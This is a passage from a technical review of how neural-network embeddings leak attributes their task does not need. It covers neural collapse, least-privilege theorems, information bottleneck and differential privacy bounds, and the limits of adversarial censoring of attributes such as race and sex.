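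Even small differences left among embeddings after training can be enough to recover information the task didn't require. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its embeddings had apparently collapsed into five clusters. They then used an algorithm to split each cluster into two groups without using the original labels, and trained a linear probe on those groups.

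The probe sorted new images into the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers matched the probe's groups to the class names by trying every assignment and keeping the best, a reasonable way to score unlabelled groups. The division within clusters was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. Like the two photographs in the pose example, the airplanes and dogs were very close together by the standard of the task but still easy to separate.

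Yang and colleagues found the effect in two families of networks but not in a third, VGG. When they used natural groupings from a larger collection, the networks merged crabs with lobsters and bicycles with motorcycles. Networks are apparently more likely to merge things that share a label if those things also look alike.

### Class collapse

The failure to separate subclasses within a class is known as class collapse, and researchers have studied it mostly in supervised contrastive learning. This method rewards similar embeddings for images with the same label and dissimilar embeddings for the rest. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, analysed this version of the loss:

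$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)\cdot f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding, $x^+$ is another image from the same class and $x^-$ is any image. They asked whether a network that minimises this loss must lose the distinction between, say, fluffy dogs and smooth-coated ones.

Training a linear model for one task doesn't always preserve information about other attributes. Every solution that minimises the loss maps all training images of dogs to one point. But the training images don't constrain the weights in every direction, so some of these solutions still separate fluffy dogs from smooth ones almost perfectly in new images. The solution with the smallest weights doesn't separate them at all. Since the loss is equally low in both cases, which attributes survive also depends on which solution the training procedure tends to find.

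Xue and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on 20 broad classes and tested linear probes on their 100 subclasses. The probes' accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, then dropped, much as information about pose rose and fell in Dhar and colleagues' networks. In a comparison of finished networks, the accuracy was 26%. Each broad class contains five subclasses, so guessing at random within the correct class would score 20%. The finished network therefore retained almost nothing that a linear probe could use to tell subclasses within a class apart.

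Adding a second loss that rewards telling individual images apart raised the accuracy to 41%. The researchers suspect that ordinary training gradually moves the network towards simple solutions, which makes it unlearn the subclasses. They proved that the network learns the subclasses early on, but only observed the later unlearning in experiments.

### Losses that discard more

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine training losses directly. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks with each loss to classify photographs from ImageNet. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes on the embeddings for eight other tasks. To measure how tightly the embeddings clustered by class, they calculated

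$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between embeddings in the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all embeddings. Complete collapse would give 1. The table shows four of the losses, with car recognition as the other task:

| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation ($R^2$) | Cars, frozen network | Cars, whole network retrained |
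|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average accuracy on the other tasks was −0.93. The researchers confirmed the connection by varying the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45% to 26%. Two networks can therefore be equally good at the task they were trained on but differ greatly in what other information a probe can read from them.

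The exception was a collection of pet photographs, where slightly more separation helped. Twenty-five of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, so the original labels already covered most of the distinctions a probe had to make.

Face recognition uses losses closely related to cosine softmax. Kornblith and colleagues didn't test losses with a margin, such as ArcFace's, but their results fit those of Terhörst and colleagues, who got lower attribute scores from ArcFace than from FaceNet.

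When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on cars, the original loss made almost no difference (last column of the table). They found that networks trained with different losses diverged only in roughly the last third of their layers, which retraining changes a great deal anyway. A more aggressive loss may therefore give a stored embedding some protection, but it offers little against someone who has the network and enough data to retrain it.

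### Telling a recogniser what to forget

Engineers can train an encoder to unlearn specific unwanted attributes rather than rely on the task loss to discard them. In experiments in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*, a branch of the network was trained to predict these attributes, and the encoder received the reverse of the training signal that would have improved the branch's predictions.

Unlearning accessories improved recognition very little. A recogniser trained on identity alone averaged 84.13% accuracy over five tests. Training it to predict attributes of the eyes, nose and mouth as well raised the average to 84.66%, and making it unlearn hats and earrings too raised it to 84.74%. That last gain of 0.08 points could easily be chance, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the five tests when unlearning was added.

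Unlearning hair instead lowered the average to 84.04%, with losses on four of the five tests. The researchers had classed hair as irrelevant to identity, and they interpret the drop as a sign that the recogniser was using hair as a shortcut. People in these collections tend to have the same hair from one photograph to the next, so as a clue to identity for this recogniser, hair was more like sex than pose.

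## Proven limits on revealing only what a task needs

Stadler and colleagues proved that no useful embedding can reveal only what its task requires if every label is at least slightly uncertain. Proponents of model partitioning had hoped for such embeddings but described the goal only informally, so Stadler and colleagues first defined it formally. Under their condition, no choice of loss can fully achieve the goal, although Kornblith and colleagues showed that changing the loss can change how much an embedding reveals without changing its accuracy. The proof is sound, but it guarantees less about ordinary attributes than it first appears to.

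### A definition of least privilege

Least privilege began as a rule of computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder proposed that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Stadler and colleagues treat the ability to learn an attribute as a privilege. (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, use the term differently, for limiting which internal computations a language model can perform on a request.)

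Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the task label and $Z$ the embedding. The utility of the embedding is the factor by which it improves guesses of the label, on a logarithmic scale:

$$U = \log_2 \frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } Y \text{ without } Z]}$$

Stadler and colleagues measure leakage about any other attribute $A$ in the same way. They assume an attacker who always picks the most probable answer, so the results cover every probe anyone could train. Because the measure is a ratio, raising the attacker's chance of guessing correctly from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 100%.

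Their first definition, the unconditional one, requires that for every attribute except the label itself,

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } A \text{ from } Z]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } A \text{ without } Z]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ means stricter protection. This is too much to ask, because a user who wants a service to work must at least let it learn the label, and the label reveals other things. In the face photographs that the researchers used, the labels "attractive" and "male" have a correlation of −0.31, so a service that correctly predicts the first also learns something about the second. They call this fundamental leakage. Their second definition compares the attacker with someone who already knows the label:

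$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } A \text{ from } Z \text{ and } Y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } A \text{ from } Y]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

If an attacker can correctly guess a person's sex 60% of the time from the label alone and 90% of the time with the embedding, the ratio is 1.5 and $\gamma$ is at least 0.58.

### The trade-off theorems

Both theorems assume that every label has a positive probability for every input. Stadler and colleagues consider this realistic where annotators make mistakes or the label is a matter of opinion, such as whether someone is smiling. Under this assumption, an embedding that meets either definition with a given $\gamma$ has a utility of at most $\gamma$.

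Suppose an embedding raises accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no task from 50% to 90%. Its utility is $\log_2 1.8$, or about 0.85, so it can't meet either definition with a $\gamma$ below 0.85. It must therefore make a correct guess of some other attribute at least 1.8 times as likely. Under the second definition, this holds even for someone who already knows the label.

The proof relies on a quantity called maximal leakage, from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. It is the largest improvement in guessing that $Z$ gives for any attribute of $X$, including attributes that involve some randomness. Finding it seems to require checking infinitely many attributes, but Issa and colleagues proved a simple formula:

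$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Z) = \log_2 \sum_z \max_x P(z \mid x)$$

Leakage is the base-2 logarithm of a sum over all possible embeddings $z$, where each term is the highest probability with which any input produces $z$. An encoder that ignores its input has a sum of 1 and leaks 0 bits. One that sorts photographs into eight groups and outputs only the group has a sum of 8 and leaks 3 bits.

The label is one of the things an attacker could guess about the input, so the embedding's utility can't exceed the maximal leakage. Telling the attacker the label normally lowers the maximal leakage, because it rules out some inputs and the maximum then covers only those that remain. But if every label is possible for every input, the label rules out no inputs and the maximal leakage stays the same. The maximal leakage is therefore at least as large as the utility under both definitions.

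The unconditional theorem holds whenever two different inputs can have the same label. This condition is much weaker than the full assumption and is met in almost any task. But the theorem is also less informative because, as Stadler and colleagues point out, the leaking attribute can be almost identical to the label.

### Which attribute has to leak

The theorems guarantee that some attribute leaks, but not that a dangerous one does. The leaking attribute can be very artificial, as in the following example. The task is to predict whether an annotator will say that the person in a photograph is smiling, and there are 100 equally common photographs. For half of them, 90% of annotators say yes, and for the other half, 10% do. An encoder that outputs a single bit, indicating which half the photograph is in, raises accuracy from 50% to 90%.

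The bit also doubles an attacker's chance of guessing which photograph it came from, from 1% to 2%. But an attacker who knows the annotator's label already has a 1.8% chance, so the bit improves on the label only by a factor of 1.11. The factor is no larger for any other attribute of the photographs that an attacker might try to guess, because an attacker who has only the label can guess the bit correctly nine times out of ten. That attacker's chance of success is therefore at least nine-tenths that of an attacker who has the bit.

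Yet the second theorem guarantees a factor of at least 1.8, because the definition allows attributes that depend on the annotator's answer as well as the photograph. Suppose someone attaches a random number from 1 to 9 to a photograph whenever the annotator gives the usual answer for it. The attribute is the photograph together with its number, if it has one. An attacker who knows that the answer was "smiling" then faces 500 equally likely possibilities, 450 with numbers and 50 without. The bit reveals whether there is a number, which doubles the attacker's average chance of guessing the attribute from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250. The theorem holds, but it is hard to see how this leak could harm anyone.

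The gap widens as the labels become more certain. If annotators give the usual answer 99.9% of the time, the theorem guarantees a factor of almost 2, while no attribute of the photographs alone gains more than a factor of 1.001. Stadler and colleagues suggest that future work could get a better trade-off by considering only some attributes, such as those that can be identified efficiently. In this example, excluding attributes that depend on the annotator would remove most of the guaranteed leakage.

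A real encoder outputs hundreds of numbers and may leak far more than this one-bit encoder. The theorems limit how good an encoder can be, but they don't show how much a typical one leaks.

### When the input settles the label

If the label is a fixed function of the input, the second theorem doesn't apply, and an encoder can achieve perfect least privilege by outputting only the label. Everything the output reveals is then fundamental leakage. When the input doesn't fully determine the label, the only encoders with $\gamma = 0$ are useless ones whose output doesn't depend on the input.

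Face recognition is closer to the case where the label is certain, since it is more natural to treat a photograph of Bono as definitely showing Bono. For the theorem to apply to a face recogniser, every photograph would need some chance of showing every person in the training data. Labelling errors might provide a tiny chance, but then the attribute that leaks could be as artificial as a photograph with a random number attached.

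For a fixed list of people, such as the employees of one company, a phone could therefore recognise the face and send only a name. The name would reveal the person's sex to anyone who could look the person up, but it would reveal nothing about head pose. A passport gate can't do this because the traveller isn't on the encoder's list. It would need an encoder that shows neural collapse on people it wasn't trained on. The second theorem doesn't rule this out, although ArcFace is far from achieving it.

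Releasing only the answer also means withholding the scores the model gives to possible words. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process images and text whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. The scores for "yes" and "no" revealed little except how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Linear probes given the scores of more words could also reliably predict the object's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned, and to some degree the properties of other objects.

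### The information bottleneck

An older approach is to reward an encoder directly for discarding information. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for an embedding that maximises

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The second term is the penalty that discourages an encoder from keeping surplus information. With 1,024 equally common people, an embedding that carries 10 bits about identity and 2 bits about pose scores $10 - 12\beta$, while one that carries only the identity bits scores $10 - 10\beta$.

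Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) proved in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that when the label is a function of the input, a copy of the label is optimal for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1. They consider many if not most real classification tasks to be of this kind. They saw the result as a warning, because researchers had hoped that the bottleneck would find interesting ways of compressing the input. For privacy, however, a representation that contains only the label is ideal.

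But mutual information is a poor measure of how dangerous a leak is, because it averages over cases. Issa and colleagues give an example from Smith, in which a system holds a random 128-bit key. One leak reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. Another always reveals the first 17 bits. The second leak looks slightly worse when measured by mutual information, at 17 bits compared with about 16.2. But an attacker can guess the whole key at least an eighth of the time after the first leak, and practically never after the second. Stadler and colleagues use maximal leakage for this reason.

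Neither measure is specific to one attribute. In *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy*, Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar (2026) also require the embedding to contain no information about one chosen sensitive attribute.

### Local differential privacy

Another way to limit leakage is to add enough randomness that no output says much about any input. An encoder satisfies local differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every output $z$,

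$$\frac{P(z \mid x)}{P(z \mid x')} \le 2^{\varepsilon}$$

Differential privacy grew out of an impossibility result. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) recounts how Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release of data can prevent every disclosure, because an attacker may have other information to combine with the released data.

Stadler and colleagues proved that any encoder with local differential privacy at $\varepsilon$ also meets their second definition with $\gamma = \varepsilon$. They conclude that, when labels are uncertain, least-privilege learning can't be an alternative to differential privacy that loses less utility. This conclusion is too strong because, although the same upper limit on utility applies to both, an encoder may be able to get much closer to it under one than under the other.

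The one-bit smile encoder meets the least-privilege definition with $\gamma = 1$ and is 90% accurate. Local differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ requires it to send the wrong bit a third of the time, which cuts accuracy to 63%. In return, local differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee, because it limits what any single output can reveal about anyone, whereas the least-privilege definition limits an attacker's average success.

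### Experiments with twelve face attributes

The theorems don't predict how much real networks reveal about attributes that people care about, so the experiments by Stadler and colleagues add important evidence. They used LFWA+, a collection of 13,143 face photographs with many yes-or-no labels, and picked 12 attributes, such as smiling and heavy makeup, whose labels they expected to be subjective. For each attribute, they trained a small image network to predict it and had an attacker try to infer the others.

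The attacker had a fifth of the photographs, with all their labels. The researchers measured fundamental leakage by counting how often the target attribute occurred with each task label. They trained a set of 50 decision trees to predict the attribute from the task label and the embedding together. They repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results.

For every task, the embedding revealed more about at least one other attribute than about the one it was trained to detect. A network trained to detect smiles revealed whether a person was white, and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a good deal about a person's sex.

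The comparison with utility makes the result look more striking than it is. If 80% of the faces share the same task label, even a perfect classifier has a utility of only 0.32, which a moderate leak can exceed. With so many target attributes, the largest estimate is also likely to be somewhat too high by chance. But neither problem affects the basic finding that the embeddings reveal attributes beyond what the label implies.

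The researchers then retrained each network while censoring the attribute that had leaked most, by training the encoder to make a second model worse at predicting it. Leakage of that attribute fell, but in every case the leakage of another attribute still exceeded the network's utility. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect and report that suppressing one attribute increases the leakage of another. Part of the effect could occur without any increase, because the attribute that leaked second most before censoring may have become the one that leaked most afterward.

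The pattern also held for a larger image network, for earlier layers, and for a model trained on hospital records. With a different censoring method on census data, leakage exceeded utility for two of the four attributes tested. Audits of a censored embedding should therefore test many attributes, including those nobody tried to remove. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) gives similar advice about the camera and sensor data that robots share, since two versions of the data that serve a task equally well can expose different private information.

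### The price of hiding one attribute

Hiding a single named attribute is easier, and how much it reduces performance on the task depends on how closely the attribute is related to the task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung is visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

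Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a lower limit on the errors that hiding an attribute causes:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{D} - \sqrt{\mathrm{Adv}}\right)^2$$

The left side is the sum of the task's error rates for people with and without the attribute. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the task label's distribution differs between the two groups, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the attacker's advantage, from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. The bound applies when $\mathrm{Adv}$ is no larger than $D$.

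For the X-rays, $D$ is about 0.49, so Zhao and colleagues' theorem implies that if tubes are completely hidden, the two error rates add up to at least 0.24. Simple counting raises that minimum to 0.77. If the embedding reveals nothing about tubes, a classifier must report a collapsed lung equally often in both groups, but the true rates are 88% and 11%, so the error rates must add up to at least the difference. In general, the error rates add up to at least the difference between the true rates minus the attacker's advantage. This bound is always at least twice Zhao and colleagues' bound, so their theorem is correct but understates the minimum error.

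Both limits are zero when the task label is equally common with and without the attribute, so neither limit implies that hiding a nuisance attribute such as head pose must worsen task performance.

Other bounds measure the loss in bits. A theorem in *PASS* (2025) implies that an embedding that reveals nothing about an attribute $A$ can carry at most $H(Y \mid A)$ bits about the task label $Y$, which is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $A$ is known. For the X-rays, this is 0.50 of the 0.65 bits in the diagnosis. The loss is fairly small because only 7% of the images show a tube. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the corresponding limit when the future task is unknown. If an embedding identifies 1,024 equally common people, half of them women, hiding sex perfectly leaves at most 9 of its 10 bits.

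Zhao and colleagues also compared nine training methods on census records and over 20,000 images of faces. Methods that train an encoder against an attacker gave the best balance between accuracy and hiding the chosen attribute. The two methods based on differential privacy either lost much more accuracy or hid too little. This is expected, because they add noise without regard to which attribute needs protection.

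He and colleagues proved that if an attribute is associated with the task, a useful embedding that reveals nothing about the attribute on its own must reveal something about it to anyone who also knows the task label. Suppose a score for collapsed lungs averages 1 among patients with a collapsed lung and 0 among the rest. Patients with tubes then average 0.88 and those without average 0.11. Making these averages equal while keeping the score useful requires scoring patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on whether they have a tube.

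They found this in the X-rays. After applying a standard erasure method, they trained attackers to detect tubes from the altered embeddings alone. The attackers reached an AUC of 0.80, lower than the 0.89 from the diagnosis alone. Yet the embeddings still contained information about tubes that the diagnosis didn't provide. An attacker who also knew the diagnosis could distinguish patients with and without tubes within the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.77.

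## Removing attributes by adversarial training

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) notes that an encoder can, in principle, remove any attribute that is independent of the task label without getting worse at its task. The usual way to train such an encoder is to add a second predictor, called the adversary, to the network. The classifier predicts the task label from the embedding, and the adversary predicts the attribute. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier does well and the adversary does badly.

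### One step of training

Song and Shmatikov write the objective as

$$\min_{E,\,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma \log p_D(a \mid z) - \log p_C(y \mid z)\right], \qquad z = E(x)$$

Here $p_D$ is the probability that the adversary $D$ gives to the correct attribute $a$, and $p_C$ is the probability that the classifier $C$ gives to the correct label $y$. The inner maximisation finds the best adversary for the current encoder. The outer minimisation finds an encoder and classifier that predict the label well while making that adversary predict the attribute badly. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the weight on hiding the attribute.

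Solving this exactly would mean training an adversary to completion after every change to the encoder, which would be far too slow. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced a shortcut called gradient reversal. They wanted networks trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated ones, to work on another, so the attribute they hid was which collection an image came from. One training step goes like this:

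1. The encoder turns a batch of examples into embeddings.
2. The classifier predicts each example's label, and the adversary predicts its attribute. Comparing these with the correct answers gives two losses, $L_y$ and $L_a$.
3. The procedure calculates how each loss would change with each parameter. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce $L_y$ and the adversary to reduce $L_a$.
4. On its way back to the encoder, the adversary's gradient passes through a layer that multiplies it by $-\lambda$. With step size $\mu$, the encoder's parameters $\theta$ change by

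$$\Delta\theta = -\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Suppose the task gradient for one encoder parameter is 0.2 and the adversary's gradient is −0.5. Raising the parameter would then slightly hurt the task and make the attribute easier to read. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the update lowers the parameter by 0.07. Without the reversal, the update would raise it by 0.03, which would help the adversary.

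Engineers discard the adversary after training. Even if it ended up no better than guessing, the attribute may still be present. Ganin and Lempitsky noted that the adversary's loss measures how distinguishable two groups are only if the adversary is the best possible one.

### Chance accuracy that did not last

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether that condition holds in practice. They trained small networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji (positive or negative) or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the tweet author's race, sex and age group. The race labels came from a program that used the author's location and choice of words, so they partly reflect dialect. Every label was evenly split, so random guessing would score 50%.

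During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe, with the same design as the adversary, on the same tweets. In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the fresh probe's was 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%.

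| Task and hidden attribute | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the first experiment, adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. For sex and age it removed only about a fifth, and task performance fell by about two points. But the adversary's accuracy was near 50% in all four experiments, so it did not indicate how much information was left.

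Elazar and Goldberg also tried strengthening the adversary, with hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of $\lambda$, and several adversaries at once. The results were mixed. Five adversaries reduced the fresh probe's accuracy on race to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task at all. In another experiment, where sentiment and race were correlated in the training data, the probe was more accurate with larger adversaries (64–69%) than with the standard one (61%). No setting worked best in every experiment, and none removed an attribute completely.

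### Why a fresh probe succeeds

Part of the answer is mathematical. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, point out that the information an embedding carries about an attribute depends on the best possible predictor, while training uses whatever adversary is at hand:

$$I(z;a) = H(a) - \min_{r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 r(a \mid z)\right] \;\ge\; H(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_D(a \mid z)\right]$$

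For an attribute that half the people have, $H(a)$ is 1 bit. An adversary that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so the right-hand side is zero. The embedding could then contain no information about the attribute, or a better predictor could extract almost the whole bit from it. Training the encoder lowers the right-hand side, but it can do so by making the adversary worse without removing any information about the attribute.

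Reversing the gradient also rewards the encoder more for making the adversary confidently wrong than for making it uncertain. With two possible answers, an adversary that gives each a 50% chance has a loss of 1 bit, while one that gives the correct answer only a 1% chance has a loss of 6.6 bits. But if the adversary is consistently wrong, the attribute can still be recovered by swapping its answers.

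An encoder might put men at 1 and women at −1 on some coordinate. Once the adversary has learned to read the sign, the encoder can raise the adversary's loss by swapping the two groups' values. The adversary relearns the signs, and the encoder swaps them again. Averaged over training, the adversary is right about half the time, but a probe trained on embeddings frozen at any point can predict sex perfectly from that coordinate.

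Real cases are unlikely to be this obvious, but *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar. The researchers tried penalising the encoder whenever the adversary gave the correct answer a high probability. With two-valued attributes, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the opposite value, and a fresh probe could still recover the attribute. For those attributes, they relied on a loss that rewards the encoder when the adversary gives both values similar probabilities.

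Elazar and Goldberg tested whether race was still detectable because the encoder had overfitted, hiding race only in the tweets it was trained on. They ruled this out by training new probes on 90% of those tweets and testing them on the other 10%, where the probes were still right 58% to 64% of the time. The tweets whose writers' race the probes consistently got right contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes disagreed. Training adjusts a rare word's embedding only a few times, which may be too few to remove the word's association with one group.

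But rare words can't be the main cause. The researchers combined parts of an ordinary encoder with parts of their best-protected one. When they used protected word embeddings with an ordinary recurrent layer, which combines the words into a sentence, a probe could predict race with 67.8% accuracy. Accuracy was only 59.3% with ordinary embeddings and a protected recurrent layer, so most of the leak came from how the network combined words.

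### Compression instead of an adversary

Moyer and colleagues propose replacing the adversary with a penalty that can't fall below the true amount of information. Since the encoder sees only the input $x$, the information in $z$ about the attribute satisfies

$$I(z;a) \;\le\; I(z;x) - H(x \mid a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z, a)\right]$$

The last term comes from a decoder, a network that reconstructs the input from the embedding and the attribute. Because the decoder receives the attribute directly, encoding it in the embedding as well does not improve the reconstruction.

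Suppose a photograph carries 12 bits, one of which is the person's sex, and the decoder is perfect. An embedding with all 12 bits has a penalty of $12 - 11 + 0 = 1$ bit. One with only the 11 other bits has a penalty of $11 - 11 + 0 = 0$. One with only five of those 11 bits lacks six that the decoder needs, so its penalty is $5 - 11 + 6 = 0$. In each case the penalty equals the leak. With a worse decoder, the penalty would overstate the leak, which is safer than understating it.

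For a network with a task, they combine this penalty with the information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a noisy embedding with distribution $q(z \mid x)$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y \mid z)\right] - (\beta+\lambda)\,KL\left[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,q(z)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z,a)\right]$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second penalises embeddings for varying with the input at all, and the third rewards the decoder's reconstructions.

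On 45,222 US census records, a fresh probe identified people's sex 88.8% of the time after adversarial training and 77.6% after the new method. Always guessing the more common sex would be right 67.5% of the time. The two networks had similar task accuracy, at 83% and 84%. The new method therefore removed more of the information about sex, but not all of it, because a small penalty on an upper limit doesn't force the limit to zero.

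Like Elazar and Goldberg, Moyer and colleagues found that the adversary did badly during training but a fresh one easily predicted the attribute. They could not reproduce the low leakage that the adversarial method's inventors had reported, but they say this may be because their own adversary was stronger.

### Song and Shmatikov's seven networks

Song and Shmatikov tried both methods on a wider range of data. They trained fresh probes, with the same design as the adversary, on the last layer of each network. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent, followed by the network's accuracy at its own task without censoring, with adversarial censoring and with Moyer and colleagues' method.

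| Network's task and hidden attribute | Majority guess | No censoring | Adversarial | Moyer's method | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient mortality, age | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 26.6 | 84.3, 80.2, 82.6 |
| Sex, race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 90.4, 90.2, 88.2 |
| Sex, identity | 1.4 | 33.7 | 30.2 | 10.6 | 98.8, 97.9, 97.7 |
| Indoors or outdoors, scene type | 1.4 | 31.0 | 12.6 | 2.3 | 91.4, 90.8, 89.8 |
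| Age of a tweet's author, which author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | not tested | 76.2, 58.0 |
| Score of a review, which author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | not tested | 57.8, 56.8 |
| Identity, whether two faces share a photo | 68.5 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 82.0 | 77.3, 52.0, 29.6 |

Adversarial censoring usually left most of the leak in place. The biggest proportional reduction is in the last row, where censoring also made the face recogniser much worse at its task.

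Song and Shmatikov then devised a way to recover more information about the attribute from censored embeddings. The attacker needs labelled examples and the ability to run the encoder. The attacker first trains a network to predict the attribute from the inputs, then trains a small converter to turn each censored embedding into the one this network produces for the same input, and finally trains a probe on the converted embeddings. The conversion can make the remaining information about the attribute easier to use, probably because a whole embedding gives the converter much more to learn from than a single label does.

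For the network that tells men from women, the recovery method raised the accuracy on race from 53.3% to 59.4%, close to the 62.2% without censoring. But the 62.2% came from an ordinary probe, and the recovery method is evidently a better attack in general. For identity, it reached about 40% on adversarially censored embeddings, more than the ordinary probe got from uncensored ones. The comparison therefore understates how much the censoring removed. Song and Shmatikov don't report how well the recovery method does without censoring.

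### Where censoring worked

Song and Shmatikov's result for scenes contradicts their conclusion that censoring can't suppress the information that networks pick up unintentionally. Moyer's method cut the accuracy of predicting scene type from 31.0% to 2.3% and reduced performance on the main task by only 1.6 points. The recovery method raised scene-type accuracy to just 3.1%, compared with 19.7% after adversarial censoring.

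Even the remaining 2.3% accuracy may be fundamental leakage. Knowing whether a scene is indoors rules out about half of the scene types, which raises the chance of guessing the right one from 1.4% to 2.7%. Since the network gives the right answer about 90% of the time, guessing from its answer alone would be about 2.5% accurate. The probe did no better than that, so it learned nothing measurable beyond the network's answer.

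The settings suggest that this worked mainly through general compression. Song and Shmatikov used $\beta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, so only about 1% of the compression penalty came from the part meant to hide the attribute. The rest was an ordinary information bottleneck, which discards whatever the task doesn't need, including attributes nobody has named. Their tests of other settings support this explanation. Raising $\beta$ made attributes harder to infer, though it could stop the network from learning its task. On three of the collections, raising $\lambda$ ruined performance on the main task without improving privacy, which they attribute to the decoder term rewarding embeddings that retain the input.

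This compression suits tasks that need little information. Telling indoors from outdoors takes at most one bit, while identifying one of 2,000 people takes up to 11, and the same settings reduced the face recogniser's accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6%. The amount of information a task needs can't be the full explanation, because telling men from women also takes one bit, yet race remained fairly easy to infer. Still, the result for scenes shows that a network can do a simple task well while these attacks recover very little else from it.

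Classifiers trained on faces of a single race still revealed race. Song and Shmatikov note that no known technique can censor an attribute that the training data doesn't contain. This is true of adversarial training, because an adversary that sees only one race can't learn to distinguish between races. But general compression needs no attribute labels, and Song and Shmatikov didn't test whether it would have hidden race in those classifiers.

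Increasing the strength of adversarial censoring, $\gamma$, did little to remove attributes. For identity and tweet authorship, a larger $\gamma$ lowered accuracy on the main task and barely changed what a probe could infer. For race and review authorship, it made inference more accurate.

### Reusing the inner layers

Someone who has a copy of the network can ignore its censored output and build on an earlier layer. Song and Shmatikov therefore repeated their test of whether a network that tells men from women can be re-purposed to recognise individuals. This time they censored each of its five layers in turn, at three strengths, and then fine-tuned the network starting from each layer.

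Strongly censoring the last layer lowered accuracy on the main task by 0.9 points and gave little protection, since networks re-purposed to recognise people still did 1.6 to 5.6 points better than networks trained from scratch. Strongly censoring the first layer removed this advantage, but only because it stopped the network from learning anything useful. Accuracy on the main task fell by 45 points, to the level of always guessing the more common sex.

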